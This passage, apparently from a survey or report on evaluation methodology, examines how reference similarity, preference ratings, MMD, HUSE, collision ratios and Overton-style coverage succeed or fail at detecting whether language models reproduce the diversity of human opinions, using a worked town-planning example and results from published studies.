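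However, the most typical text isn't necessarily the most predictable. A text's overall predictability correlated slightly negatively with the ratings, at −0.23 for one rater and −0.05 for the other. People seem to have preferred text that was about as predictable as human writing to text that was as predictable as possible. None of these scores uses embeddings, so the study is only indirect evidence about reference similarity.

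It does include one comparison based on embeddings. MAUVE compares a whole set of machine texts with a set of human texts, and a higher score means that the sets are more alike. It ranked the five methods very differently from the raters:

| Method | MAUVE | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | 0.321 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 0.101 | 2.00 |
| Contrastive search | 0.092 | 2.30 |
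| Top-k sampling | 0.052 | 2.54 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.023 | 2.69 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.7. This could be due to chance, since there are only five methods and 50 texts from each, but it shows that the method whose individual texts people like best does not necessarily produce the most human-like set of texts.

### Metrics that agree with people can still reward empty text

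A validation study normally uses ordinary answers, so its result may not hold once people write answers, or train models, to get a high score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Each metric compared a text with a reference.

On the four datasets with numerical human ratings, language model judges' scores had correlations of 0.21 to 0.63 with those ratings, compared with −0.13 to 0.25 for BERTScore. On each dataset, the best judge's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than any other metric did. The researchers then rewrote the texts in ways meant to add no information, such as appending empty filler, or hedging or exaggerating every claim. Each of the four judges scored the rewritten texts significantly higher in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.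 GPT-5-mini, which had the highest correlation with human ratings on three of the four datasets, did so in 19.

Some of these increases may be deserved. In one kind of rewrite, a language model could reorganize the text, and a better-organized review can be more useful even if it contains nothing new. A higher score for exaggeration is harder to defend.

BERTScore sometimes rose when a text lost information. When Xu and colleagues compressed peer reviews from a machine-learning conference to a small fraction of their length, BERTScore rose by 1.33 standard deviations. It also rose by 0.39 when they reversed the verdicts of those reviews, but fell by 0.35 when they did this to another set of reviews.

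The researchers propose a metric that gives no credit for generic content. A language model splits the reference into separate statements and checks which of them the answer supports. It then does the same with references from unrelated tasks:

score = share of the reference's statements supported − share of unrelated statements supported

A remark such as "the paper is clearly written" supports statements in many reviews, so most of its credit cancels out. None of the 30 tests significantly raised this score. The metric was harder to manipulate than the best judge, but its correlation with human ratings was lower on every dataset, at only 0.20 to 0.47.

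Subtracting the credit for generic content removes one shared cause of high scores, but the metric still can't identify a good answer that is missing from the references.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

An evaluator should first decide what counts as high or low on each measure. This means comparing the similarity score with the floor and ceiling for the question and considering which opponent the win rate was measured against.

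Disagreements over single answers are often noise. In the typicality example, where the correlation is 0.5, about a third of answers would be above the median on one measure and below it on the other, assuming normally distributed scores. With averages over 25 questions, this would happen to only about 9% of models. A disagreement between well-measured averages is therefore a better reason to look for a real difference.

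**High scores on both measures** are good evidence that an answer is acceptable, because an unacceptable answer would have to get past both. Suppose 80% of answers are acceptable, and each measure passes 90% of those. Similarity also passes 40% of the unacceptable answers, and ratings pass 20%. Among answers that pass the ratings alone, about 95% are acceptable. If the measures make their mistakes independently, this rises to about 98% among answers that pass both. If every unacceptable answer that passes the ratings also passes similarity, it is about 94%, so adding similarity does not help.

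High scores on both measures can justify using a model to draft single answers, but they don't show that the model covers the range of answers in the population. In the town example, Model A answers "housing" every time, and every one of those answers could score high on both.

**When similarity is high and ratings are low,** the answer probably shares the references' topic and wording but has a flaw that people notice, such as a reversed opinion or a factual error. The raters and the reference population may also want different things. An evaluator can check by reading the answer beside its closest reference and asking members of the reference population to rate both.

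AutoSurvey shows that similarity can reveal little about preference. Its outlines and main text were about equally similar to human ones, with scores of 0.63 and 0.65, but language model judges preferred its outlines to the human ones 73% of the time and its main text only 30% of the time. These win rates varied considerably between judges.

**Similarity is low and ratings are high.** The model may have found a good answer that no reference writer gave, such as the clinic. It may also have written something polished that impresses raters but doesn't resemble what the population thinks. More reference answers would help show whether the idea is rare or was missing from a small sample. Low similarity is no reason to reject the answer if the purpose is to find good ideas, but a high rating doesn't make it a substitute for a survey of residents.

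**Both scores are low.** Most of these answers are probably off topic, garbled or refusals, and an evaluator looking for one useful answer can reasonably reject them. But the shared causes also lower the scores of unusual answers. If a few residents want to leave the school empty for the bats, a model's answer that matches theirs may score low on both measures. An evaluator who removes every answer with two low scores before measuring diversity could remove the answers that make the population varied.

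## Why can a model without diversity score well on both measures?

Reference similarity and preference ratings both score each answer separately, and the evaluator then averages the scores. A model can get the highest possible average by giving its best-scoring answer every time. This follows from how averages work, so a better encoder or a larger survey doesn't change it.

### The argument from averages

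The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each measure scores an answer without regard to the model's other answers to the same question.
2. A model's result on a question is the average of those scores.
3. An average can't be higher than the highest score that goes into it.
4. Therefore, no model can do better on a question than one that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

To prove this formally, let q(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, s(y) the score of that answer, and y* the answer with the highest score. Then:

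average score = Σ q(y) × s(y)

≤ Σ q(y) × s(y*) = s(y*)

The second line replaces every score with the highest one, which can't lower the total, and the probabilities add up to 1. Franca and Tong (2026) give the same proof in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* and note that it also covers win rates against fixed opponents.

Combining the two measures in a weighted sum doesn't help. The sum of, say, 0.3 times an answer's similarity and 0.7 times its rating is also a score for that answer, so the same proof applies.

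When each answer is scored separately, a model can vary among answers that tie for the highest score without lowering its average. It gets no credit for the variety, though, and its average falls if it also gives answers that score below the best one.

The proof shows that a model can get the best score on each measure by repeating one answer, but the best answer may differ between the measures. A model without diversity does well on both only if a single answer scores well on both. Whether such an answer exists is an empirical question, but it is likely because some traits, such as typicality, raise both scores.

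The proof also doesn't cover every way of combining the measures. For example, if an evaluator sets a separate pass mark for each average, a model that alternates between an answer with high similarity and an answer with high ratings might pass, even if neither answer would pass alone. These pass marks would reward a mixture of answers, but not necessarily one that resembles what the population thinks.

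### Reference similarity favors the average direction

We can also work out which answer gets the highest reference similarity. Scale all embeddings to length 1, which leaves their cosines unchanged. Let a be the model's answer, r₁ to rₙ the reference answers, and m the average of the reference embeddings. Then:

mean similarity = (a · r₁ + … + a · rₙ) / n = a · m = |m| × cos(a, m)

The length of m doesn't depend on the model, so the score reaches its maximum, |m|, when a points in the same direction as m. Search engines use the same fact to group documents. The patent *Concept decomposition using clustering* represents each group by its average, scaled to length 1, and describes this as the vector closest in cosine similarity to all the group's documents. *GleanVec* (2024), a method for faster searches, also finds the centers of groups this way.

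A faithful model, one that gives each answer exactly as often as people do, also has the average embedding m, so its reference similarity is m · m, or |m|². This is the population's self-similarity, the average similarity between two people's answers drawn independently. If people's embeddings differ at all, |m| is below 1 and |m|² is smaller still. For example, when the self-similarity is 0.49, the faithful model scores 0.49 and an answer in the average direction scores 0.70. A faithful model gets a smaller share of the highest possible score as people disagree more.

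The argument from averages holds even if no sensible sentence has exactly the average embedding, because at least one of the people's own answers must score |m|² or more. A model that repeats that answer does at least as well as the faithful model.

### The town example

In the town example, Model A always answers "housing", Model B matches the residents' split of 60% for housing and 40% for a park, and Model C always proposes a blend.

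To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an encoder uses only two numbers and assigns (1, 0) to "housing" and (0.6, 0.8) to "a park". The average of the residents' answers is then:

m = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 0.32)

"Housing" has a reference similarity of 0.84 and "a park" has 0.76, so Model B averages 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.808. If the blend's embedding points in the direction of m, Model C scores |m| = 0.899.

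Suppose each resident rates their own view 5, the other view 2 and the blend 4. "Housing" then averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and "a park" averages 3.2. Model B averages 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 3.56.

| Model | Answers | Reference similarity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The blend every time | 0.899 | 4.0 |
| A | "Housing" every time | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| B | 60% "housing", 40% "a park" | 0.808 | 3.56 |

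Both measures rank the models in the same order, with the only faithful model last. An evaluator who took this agreement as confirmation that the ranking is right would choose Model C, which gives an answer that no resident wrote.

Model C's place in the ratings depends on the invented rating of 4 for the blend. The blend needs more than 3.8 to beat Model A and more than 3.56 to beat Model B. If residents disliked compromises and gave the blend a 3, Model C would come last on ratings and first on similarity. Its similarity score also depends on an assumed embedding, but is less sensitive to that assumption. An embedding halfway between those of the two answers would still score 0.894.

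Model A's lead over Model B doesn't depend on the rating of 4 for a blend, since neither model proposes one. If all raters use the same two numbers and give the higher one to the answer that matches their own view, the majority answer always gets the higher average.

The result could change if one side felt more strongly. Suppose housing supporters gave the park a 4 and park supporters gave housing a 1. "Housing" would average 3.4, "a park" 4.4 and Model B 3.8, so Model B would score higher than Model A. But Model B would still score lower than a model that always answered "a park".

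The problem is easiest to see in models that give only these two answers. If h is the share of "housing", the scores are:

similarity = 0.76 + 0.08 × h

rating = 3.2 + 0.6 × h

Both scores rise steadily as h goes from 0 to 1, with no peak at 0.6. If they measured how closely a model matched the town, they would be highest at 0.6.

Scoring each answer against its closest reference removes the penalty for variety but doesn't reward it. Models A and B would both score 1.00, and Model C would score 0.93.

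### Repeated answers in practice

*Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example with a real model, from image captioning. Five people described a photograph of a woman and a man in a kitchen, and their captions mention different details, such as the woman's red robe, the man's cooking and where the two are looking. When the researchers sampled ten captions from a leading model of the time, all ten were "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man."

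The model's caption keeps what most of the references share and leaves out the rest. Chan and colleagues explain that this is the safe choice, because any detail the model adds may be missing from a reference. They argue that averaging over references and taking the best match both encourage a single output.

One photograph is only an illustration, but their other results are consistent with it. They tested two captioning models with METEOR, a score based on shared words and synonyms. The scores fell steadily as they raised the temperature to get more varied captions. They also cite research in which human captions got lower automatic scores than model captions, even though people rated the human ones higher. We would expect this if each person mentions something the others leave out.

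Franca and Tong tested an extreme case, in which a generator produces the same text every time. They studied models that write free text without a question, which developers often judge by generative perplexity. This score measures how predictable each text is to a fixed language model, and lower is better. Their generator lists the most common tokens in order of frequency, starting again whenever it reaches the end of the list:

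| Source | News sentences | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 56.9 | 17.1 |
| Best trained model | 72.1 | 19.3 |
| The same list every time | 29.4 | 19.6 |

On news sentences, the list beat every trained model and even real text. On web pages, it came just behind the best trained model.

The list in this result is gibberish as well as repetitive, and the gibberish would probably lower its preference ratings. When Franca and Tong asked four language models to compare pairs of texts, three of them ranked the list below every trained model.

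Other researchers got similar results by repeating a single text. *SOL* (2026) gradually replaced web texts with copies of one sequence, and perplexity improved. *Open CDLM* (2026) chose one text with low perplexity and a varied vocabulary and repeated it 512 times, which improved average perplexity from 25.96 to 2.46. Developers often measure word variety as well, but this score also improved, from 4.28 to 4.42, because it measures variety within each text and can't detect that all the texts are the same.

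CoBit-M, one of the trained models in Franca and Tong's comparison, is a less artificial case. It had the best perplexity on web pages, but its texts shared far more word sequences with one another than real texts do. One language model judge ranked it third of the 12 trained models, while people ranked it ninth. The human ranking is rough because it comes from 300 comparisons of 35-word openings, but it suggests that a repetitive model does well in a preference survey only if people like the answers it repeats.

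Other studies show human ratings rising as variety falls. Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 people rate how typical each sentence was, then tested how well these ratings could distinguish machine text from human text. They used a quality score in which 1 means that the ratings can't tell the two apart, and a separate diversity score in which 1 means no loss of diversity:

| Model | Temperature | Quality | Diversity |
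|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarization | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

An evaluator who saw only the ratings would conclude that lowering the temperature made both models much better. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), people who judged each continuation separately also gave lower ratings to text from more diverse settings. Models of that period often wrote garbled text at higher temperatures, so many of the low ratings were probably deserved.

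The same incentive exists when developers use per-answer scores to train a model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, point out that rewarding single answers makes it optimal to repeat one best answer. They suggest rewarding groups of answers instead, but haven't tested this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that no quality score for single outputs can reveal the repetition, because each repeated output scores well.

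### Comparing each answer with a particular person's

An evaluator can reward some variation by comparing each answer with a particular person's reply, as in *PHORECAST*. A model that answers "housing" for everyone then gets a low score for each resident who wants a park.

But the model knows only what is in the person's profile, and the argument from averages applies again to everyone with the same profile. Suppose half the town's residents rent their homes and half own them. Of the renters, 80% want housing, compared with 40% of the owners, so the total is still 60%. If the profile gives only this fact, the reference similarities are:

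| Model's answers | Renters | Owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Housing" for everyone | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| The most common answer in each group | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Each group's real mix of answers | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A model scores higher if it learns that renters and owners differ, but not if it also captures the variation within each group. A model that reproduces both groups exactly therefore scores no better than one that answers "housing" for everyone.

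Comparing answers person by person would reward all of the population's variety only if profiles predicted people's answers perfectly. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found that profiles explained only 19% of the variation in answers to 15 attitude questions among 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey.

The researchers then gave each person's profile to two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' answers correlated with the estimated average answer for each profile at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. They correlated with the actual person's answers at only 0.28 and 0.26. So the models answered more like a typical person with the profile than real people do. An average of per-answer scores favors such typical answers, but the study doesn't show that this kind of scoring caused the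 models to give them.

Running the model repeatedly adds little of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès found that differences between runs were 12% as large as the variation among people that the profiles did not explain. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 20 survey questions on behalf of five invented people, 50 times each. In 57% of cases, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

Even a very detailed profile may barely affect a per-answer score. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to over 500 questions. They compared the twins with the same people on 164 new outcomes. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale:

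| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

All that information about a person raised accuracy by only 0.014. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, but the accuracy score barely reflected this.

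Correlation across people separates the models better because it measures whether answers vary from person to person as people's own answers do, rather than averaging per-answer scores. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't have a high correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 and twins that answer 3 and 5 are all off by one point, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. Correlation ignores how large the differences are, so twins that varied half as much as people could have a perfect correlation.

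### Showing raters several answers at once

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) observes that standard preference surveys miss diversity because they show texts one at a time or in pairs. An evaluator can instead show several answers from the same model and ask raters how varied they are. The rating then depends on the answers together, so the first premise no longer holds.

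People can distinguish varied content from varied wording fairly well. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had people write sets of responses with either high or low variety in content, using different words in both cases. For example, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", two replies to a question about the start of a film, use different words but mean almost the same thing. Other people were substantially better than any automatic measure at telling the two kinds of sets apart.

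In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave varied sets of responses low diversity ratings if the responses were poor. They reduced this problem by asking raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. People also found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once.

Later surveys have used smaller sets. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), raters compared two columns of three responses and judged variety in content and in format separately. Their instructions were to choose the other column if one was too poor to judge, so quality could still decide the result. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), participants compared two models using four responses from each.

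Such small sets can be misleading. If Model B gives three answers about the school, there is a 28% chance that all three are the same. With four answers the chance is 16%, and with ten it is below 1%. An evaluator can compensate by showing raters many different sets.

A harder problem is that raters usually don't know how varied the answers should be. Ten different proposals, including a zoo and a racetrack, would look more diverse than the residents' two, but they would represent the town less well. A variety rating is evidence of how well the answers match the population only if raters or evaluators can also compare them with human answers.

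### One answer with several views

A model can achieve Overton pluralism with a single answer. An answer that explains the case for housing and the case for a park could be useful even if the model gave it every time. A per-answer score can measure this if the survey includes the right question.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the wording of the judge's question matters. It uses a benchmark with 60 questions and people's own opinions on each. In the original version, a language model judges whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view, which often favors a response that takes one side. The researchers instead asked whether the response contains at least one view that matches the person's. The new wording suits their own models, which they trained to present several views, but it is also a fairer test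 of what those models are meant to do.

In the town example, everyone might rate a balanced answer 3 under the original question, which is below both "housing" at 3.8 and Model B at 3.56. Under the revised question, they could rate it 5. The invented rating of 4 for the blend therefore depends partly on an assumption about the survey question's wording.

Model C proposes a compromise, which is also different from covering several views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research that found a moderate negative correlation between a score for covering several political views and neutrality. Wu and Bodhwani add that evaluators need to compare the views in an answer with those that people hold, including uncommon ones, because an average score can hide the omission of a minority view.

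Reference similarity may also be low for an answer that gives a full account of people's views. Chan and colleagues expect "omnibus" captions, which combine details from many people's captions, to score poorly because they are much longer than any single reference. The short blend in the town example scores well because its invented embedding lies between the two references, but a page-long answer that reports both sides might not score well.

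An answer could even state how common each view is. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of opinion on 100 survey questions and compared its estimates with real results. They measured the error as the share of responses that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The error averaged 0.22, compared with 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 invented people and they pooled its answers. A model can therefore describe a population's disagreement more accurately than its own answers reflect it, but this doesn't make those answers diverse.

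### Low scores don't show diversity

Per-answer scores can favor a repetitive model, but a repetitive model can also score low, so a low score is not a sign of diversity. In the original town example, a model that always answers "a park" scores below Model B on both measures, with a reference similarity of 0.76 and an average rating of 3.2.

A model can also score low because its answers vary in ways that no population's answers do. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* notes that random words get a perfect result on Self-BLEU, a measure of how few word sequences a model's texts share. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) therefore requires varied sentences to offer different perspectives on the same input, so sentences that change the subject don't count as diverse. A model may also give varied, relevant answers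 at the wrong rates. One that answers "housing" and "a park" equally often would score 0.80 and 3.5, almost the same as Model B, and only a comparison with the whole set of residents' answers would show that it didn't reflect the majority.

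## Which measurements can show whether a model captures diversity?

Reference similarity compares a model's answers with people's answers. To detect whether a model repeats itself more than people do, an evaluator also has to compare the model's answers with one another and people's answers with one another. Some measurements combine all three comparisons into one score. Others measure which of the population's views the model expresses.

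### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a statistical measure of how far apart two sets are. For answers to one question, its square is:

MMD² = model's self-similarity − 2 × reference similarity + people's self-similarity

The usual embedding score is the middle term alone. The first term raises the total when a model repeats itself, and a lower total is better. The last term is the same for every model. It makes the total zero when a model answers exactly as people do, because the three averages are then equal.

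In the town example, "housing" has the embedding (1, 0) and "a park" has (0.6, 0.8). With plain cosine similarity, the three models score as follows:

| Model | Self-similarity | Reference similarity | Residents' self-similarity | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("housing" every time) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.808 | 0.128 |
| B (60% "housing", 40% "a park") | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0 |
| C (the blend every time) | 1 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.010 |

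Model B now ranks first, but Model C nearly passes. With cosine similarity and embeddings of length 1, MMD² is the squared distance between the average embeddings of the model's and the residents' answers. The blend points in the same direction as the residents' average and differs only in length (1 against 0.899), so the squared distance is about 0.101², or 0.010. Plain cosine therefore compares only the centers of the two sets and doesn't measure how the answers spread around them.

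A different similarity rule, or kernel, fixes this. The Gaussian kernel is:

k(a, b) = exp(−d² / 2v)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and the variance v controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With v = 0.1, "housing" and "a park" have a similarity of only 0.02. The blend has a similarity of 0.52 to "housing" and 0.21 to "a park", so it is no longer close to everyone at once:

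| Model | Plain cosine | Gaussian, v = 0.1 | Gaussian, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.128 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

With any variance, a Gaussian kernel gives zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. But the choice of variance can change how the other models rank. With a variance of 1, the kernel behaves much like cosine similarity, and Model C ranks above Model A. A very small variance makes paraphrases count as different answers. Even at 0.1, two paraphrases with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a kernel similarity of only 0.37. Chan and colleagues set the kernel's width from the data, using half the median distance between texts. An evaluator should also try several widths and report whether the ranking changes.

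If the evaluator compares each answer with itself when computing self-similarity, even a perfect model scores above zero on average, and the error matters most in small samples. With ten answers from Model B and ten from residents, MMD² would average about 0.09 at v = 0.1. Leaving out those self-comparisons brings the average to zero, though a single sample can still score above or below it. To test whether a score is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can pool the model's and people's answers, shuffle the labels many times and recompute the score each time.

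Hashimoto and colleagues object that measures like MMD depend on choosing a suitable kernel and need too many samples to be practical. Chan and colleagues, however, found that with at most ten model captions per image or video, their set-based measures detected differences from human captions more easily than averaged scores did. Their result is for short captions, and longer answers can differ in many more ways.

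### The collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues use a simpler comparison that leaves out reference similarity:

collision ratio = model's self-similarity / population's self-similarity

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as similar to one another as people's are. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, in which the model's answers are too alike, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, in which they vary too much.

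If the evaluator counts only identical answers as similar, self-similarity is the probability that two independent answers match. For the residents, this is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Models A and C always repeat themselves, so their self-similarity is 1 and their ratio to the residents' is 1 / 0.52 = 1.92. Model B's ratio is 1. The inverse of self-similarity is an effective number of answers. The residents have 1.92, slightly fewer than the 2 an even split would give, and Models A and C have 1.

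The ratio depends heavily on the similarity rule. With plain cosine, Model A's ratio is 1 / 0.808, or 1.24, even though its answers haven't changed. Ratios from different encoders or kernels therefore aren't comparable.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the right views are present. A model that reverses the town's percentages, answering "a park" in 60% of runs and "housing" in 40%, has a ratio of 1. So does a model that answers "a clinic" in 60% of runs and "a zoo" in 40%, though no resident gave either answer. MMD² distinguishes these models. With exact matching, it is 0.08 for the first and 1.04 for the second.

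Skobelev and colleagues prove a related result in one direction only:

|model's self-similarity − population's self-similarity| ≤ √KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit people's answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A near-perfect fit therefore requires a ratio close to 1, but even a model with a ratio of exactly 1 may fit very badly.

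Evaluators should compute the ratio for each question before summarizing it. If a model is too repetitive on half the questions and too varied on the rest, the average may still be near 1. Pooling answers across questions is worse. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that counts of distinct word sequences in a pooled set can make a model look varied even when it has memorized a single reply to each prompt.

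### Triangles and clusters

MMD needs embeddings, but Chan and colleagues also propose a test that works with any score for comparing two texts. The evaluator forms triangles from two answers by one source (the model or people) and one answer by the other, then checks whether the side joining the two same-source answers is the shortest, the middle or the longest. If the model and people answer alike, each outcome should occur about a third of the time. If the model always gives the same answer, the side joining its two answers has length zero and is never longer than the others.

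Chan and colleagues checked this test by mixing correct captions for a video with captions for other videos, and varying how many of the captions were repeats. The triangle test responded to both incorrect and repeated captions, while METEOR, a word-matching score, responded only to incorrect ones. Among real models, VLP, which wrote the same kitchen caption ten times, beat CLIPCap on standard scores but lost to it on the triangle test. VLP was better at low temperatures and fell behind as higher temperatures made its captions more varied but less fluent.

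MAUVE groups the embeddings of all the texts into clusters, counts how many texts from each source fall in each cluster, and measures the difference between the two sets of counts. If one cluster held the housing answers and another the park answers, 100% of Model A's answers would fall in the housing cluster, compared with 60% of the residents' answers.

MAUVE's designers meant it for large collections of text, and Chan and colleagues found it poorly suited to questions with only a few references. In rough estimates using five captions from each source, it detected less difference between models and people than METEOR did. It also took 295 minutes on one captioning dataset, compared with 13 for MMD. The MAUVE ranking of five ways of choosing the next token used only 50 texts per method, so unreliable clusters may explain some of its disagreement with human ratings.

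### HUSE adds the model's own probabilities

A person who reads one answer can't tell what else the model might have written. HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), by Hashimoto and colleagues, supplies that information by combining human ratings with the model's probabilities.

HUSE estimates how well the best possible judge could tell a model's sentences from people's. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this judge needs only two numbers for each sentence, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. They get the model's probability from the model itself. In place of the human probability, they use the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical the sentence is. On comments from Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often people wrote each sentence.

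The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model.
2. Record each sentence's typicality rating and its log-probability under the model, divided by its length.
3. Guess the source of each sentence from the 16 other sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers.
4. Double the share of wrong guesses.

A HUSE of 1 means the guesses were no better than chance, and 0 means they were always right. Repeating the calculation with ratings alone gives the quality score. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality, so it falls when adding the model's probabilities makes the guesses more accurate.

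Suppose people spread their answers evenly over ten equally typical sentences, and a model always writes one of them. The model's answers and people's answers get the same ratings, so the quality score is 1. A judge who also knows the model's probabilities can guess "model" when that sentence appears and "person" otherwise. The judge is wrong only about the 10% of people who wrote it, so HUSE is 0.1, and the diversity score is also 0.1.

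With real models, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the quality scores for summaries and chat. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26 for summaries and from 0.56 to 0.49 for chat, because the loss of variety outweighed the gain in quality. For example, people found "NFL's Bills shake up front office" as typical as the model's own headline for the story, but the model had almost no chance of writing it at the lower temperature.

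HUSE was 0.86 for a model that wrote single news sentences and 0.06 for one that wrote endings to short stories. Replacing the story model with a system that retrieved existing endings raised the quality score from 0.15 to 0.47 but lowered diversity from 0.91 to 0.53, and HUSE fell to 0.

A low HUSE is good evidence that a model differs from people, but a high one can't prove that it matches them, since a better judge might still tell the two apart. Calculating HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Fifty test examples were often enough for a stable result, but most tasks needed about 20 raters per sentence. All the tests used single sentences. Longer answers would be harder to evaluate, because the same proposal can have very different probabilities depending on its wording.

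### The Overton benchmark asks people whether they feel represented

Instead of estimating distances between answers, an evaluator can list the population's views and count how many the model expresses. The Overton benchmark, by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, does this by asking the people who hold each view. Its score for a single question is:

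coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints found

Weighted coverage counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it. On a question about gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. If an answer represented only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, its coverage would be 0.33 and its weighted coverage 0.66.

The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the country's mix of age, sex, ethnicity and political party. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight language models represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers identified viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, without using an encoder. A viewpoint counts as represented if its group rates an answer at least 4 on average.

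This average differs from the researchers' formal definition, under which a view is covered if most of its holders feel represented. If 60% of a group rate an answer 5 and the rest rate it 1, most of the group feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4. However, the researchers found that the models' rankings were stable when they changed the threshold.

The average coverage across models was 0.39, and the average weighted coverage was 0.48. Scores for four of the eight models, adjusted for differences between questions, show how much the choice of questions matters:

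| Model | All 60 questions | All, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

DeepSeek V3 ranked last of the eight models on political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini ranked first on political questions and second to last on the others. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini had the highest overall score. Across all 60 questions, only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average.

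Every model scored above 0.169, the score an answer would get by representing exactly one viewpoint per question. Only DeepSeek V3 exceeded, narrowly, the weighted score of 0.524 that an answer would get by representing only the largest group. Combining the best results of all eight models would raise coverage to 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from every model's answers.

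Each question drew about 60 people and had seven to ten viewpoints on average, so each viewpoint had only about six to nine people. If the ratings in a group of eight have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of about 0.35. A viewpoint's average rating could therefore easily cross the threshold of 4 by chance.

Coverage of this kind measures Overton pluralism, and a repetitive model can do well on it. In the town example, Model A represents the same one of two views every time, for a coverage of 0.5 and a weighted coverage of 0.6. Model B also represents one view per answer, but its weighted coverage is lower, averaging 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Model C would get a perfect score if both groups of residents gave its blended answer a 4 for representation. The Overton benchmark scores each answer separately, so the argument from averages applies to it too.

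### Automatic versions of the Overton benchmark

Surveying people about every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict a participant's ratings from that person's written view and ratings of other models' answers. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings.

The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human coverage scores, but in each test they replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the scores being compared were the same. The rank correlation between the eight predicted scores they publish and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked seventh on the human scores and first on the predicted ones. Some reordering is expected because the models'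 scores were close together, but the automatic version can't yet reliably rank models of similar quality.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A model used to count the views in an answer could therefore read "Housing is needed, but a park would help more people" as supporting both housing and a park.

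### Collecting views from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into statements that each express one opinion, groups similar statements and summarizes each group. A language model then checks which of the summarized views an answer expresses. Coverage of these views fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief, because the models left out opposing views.

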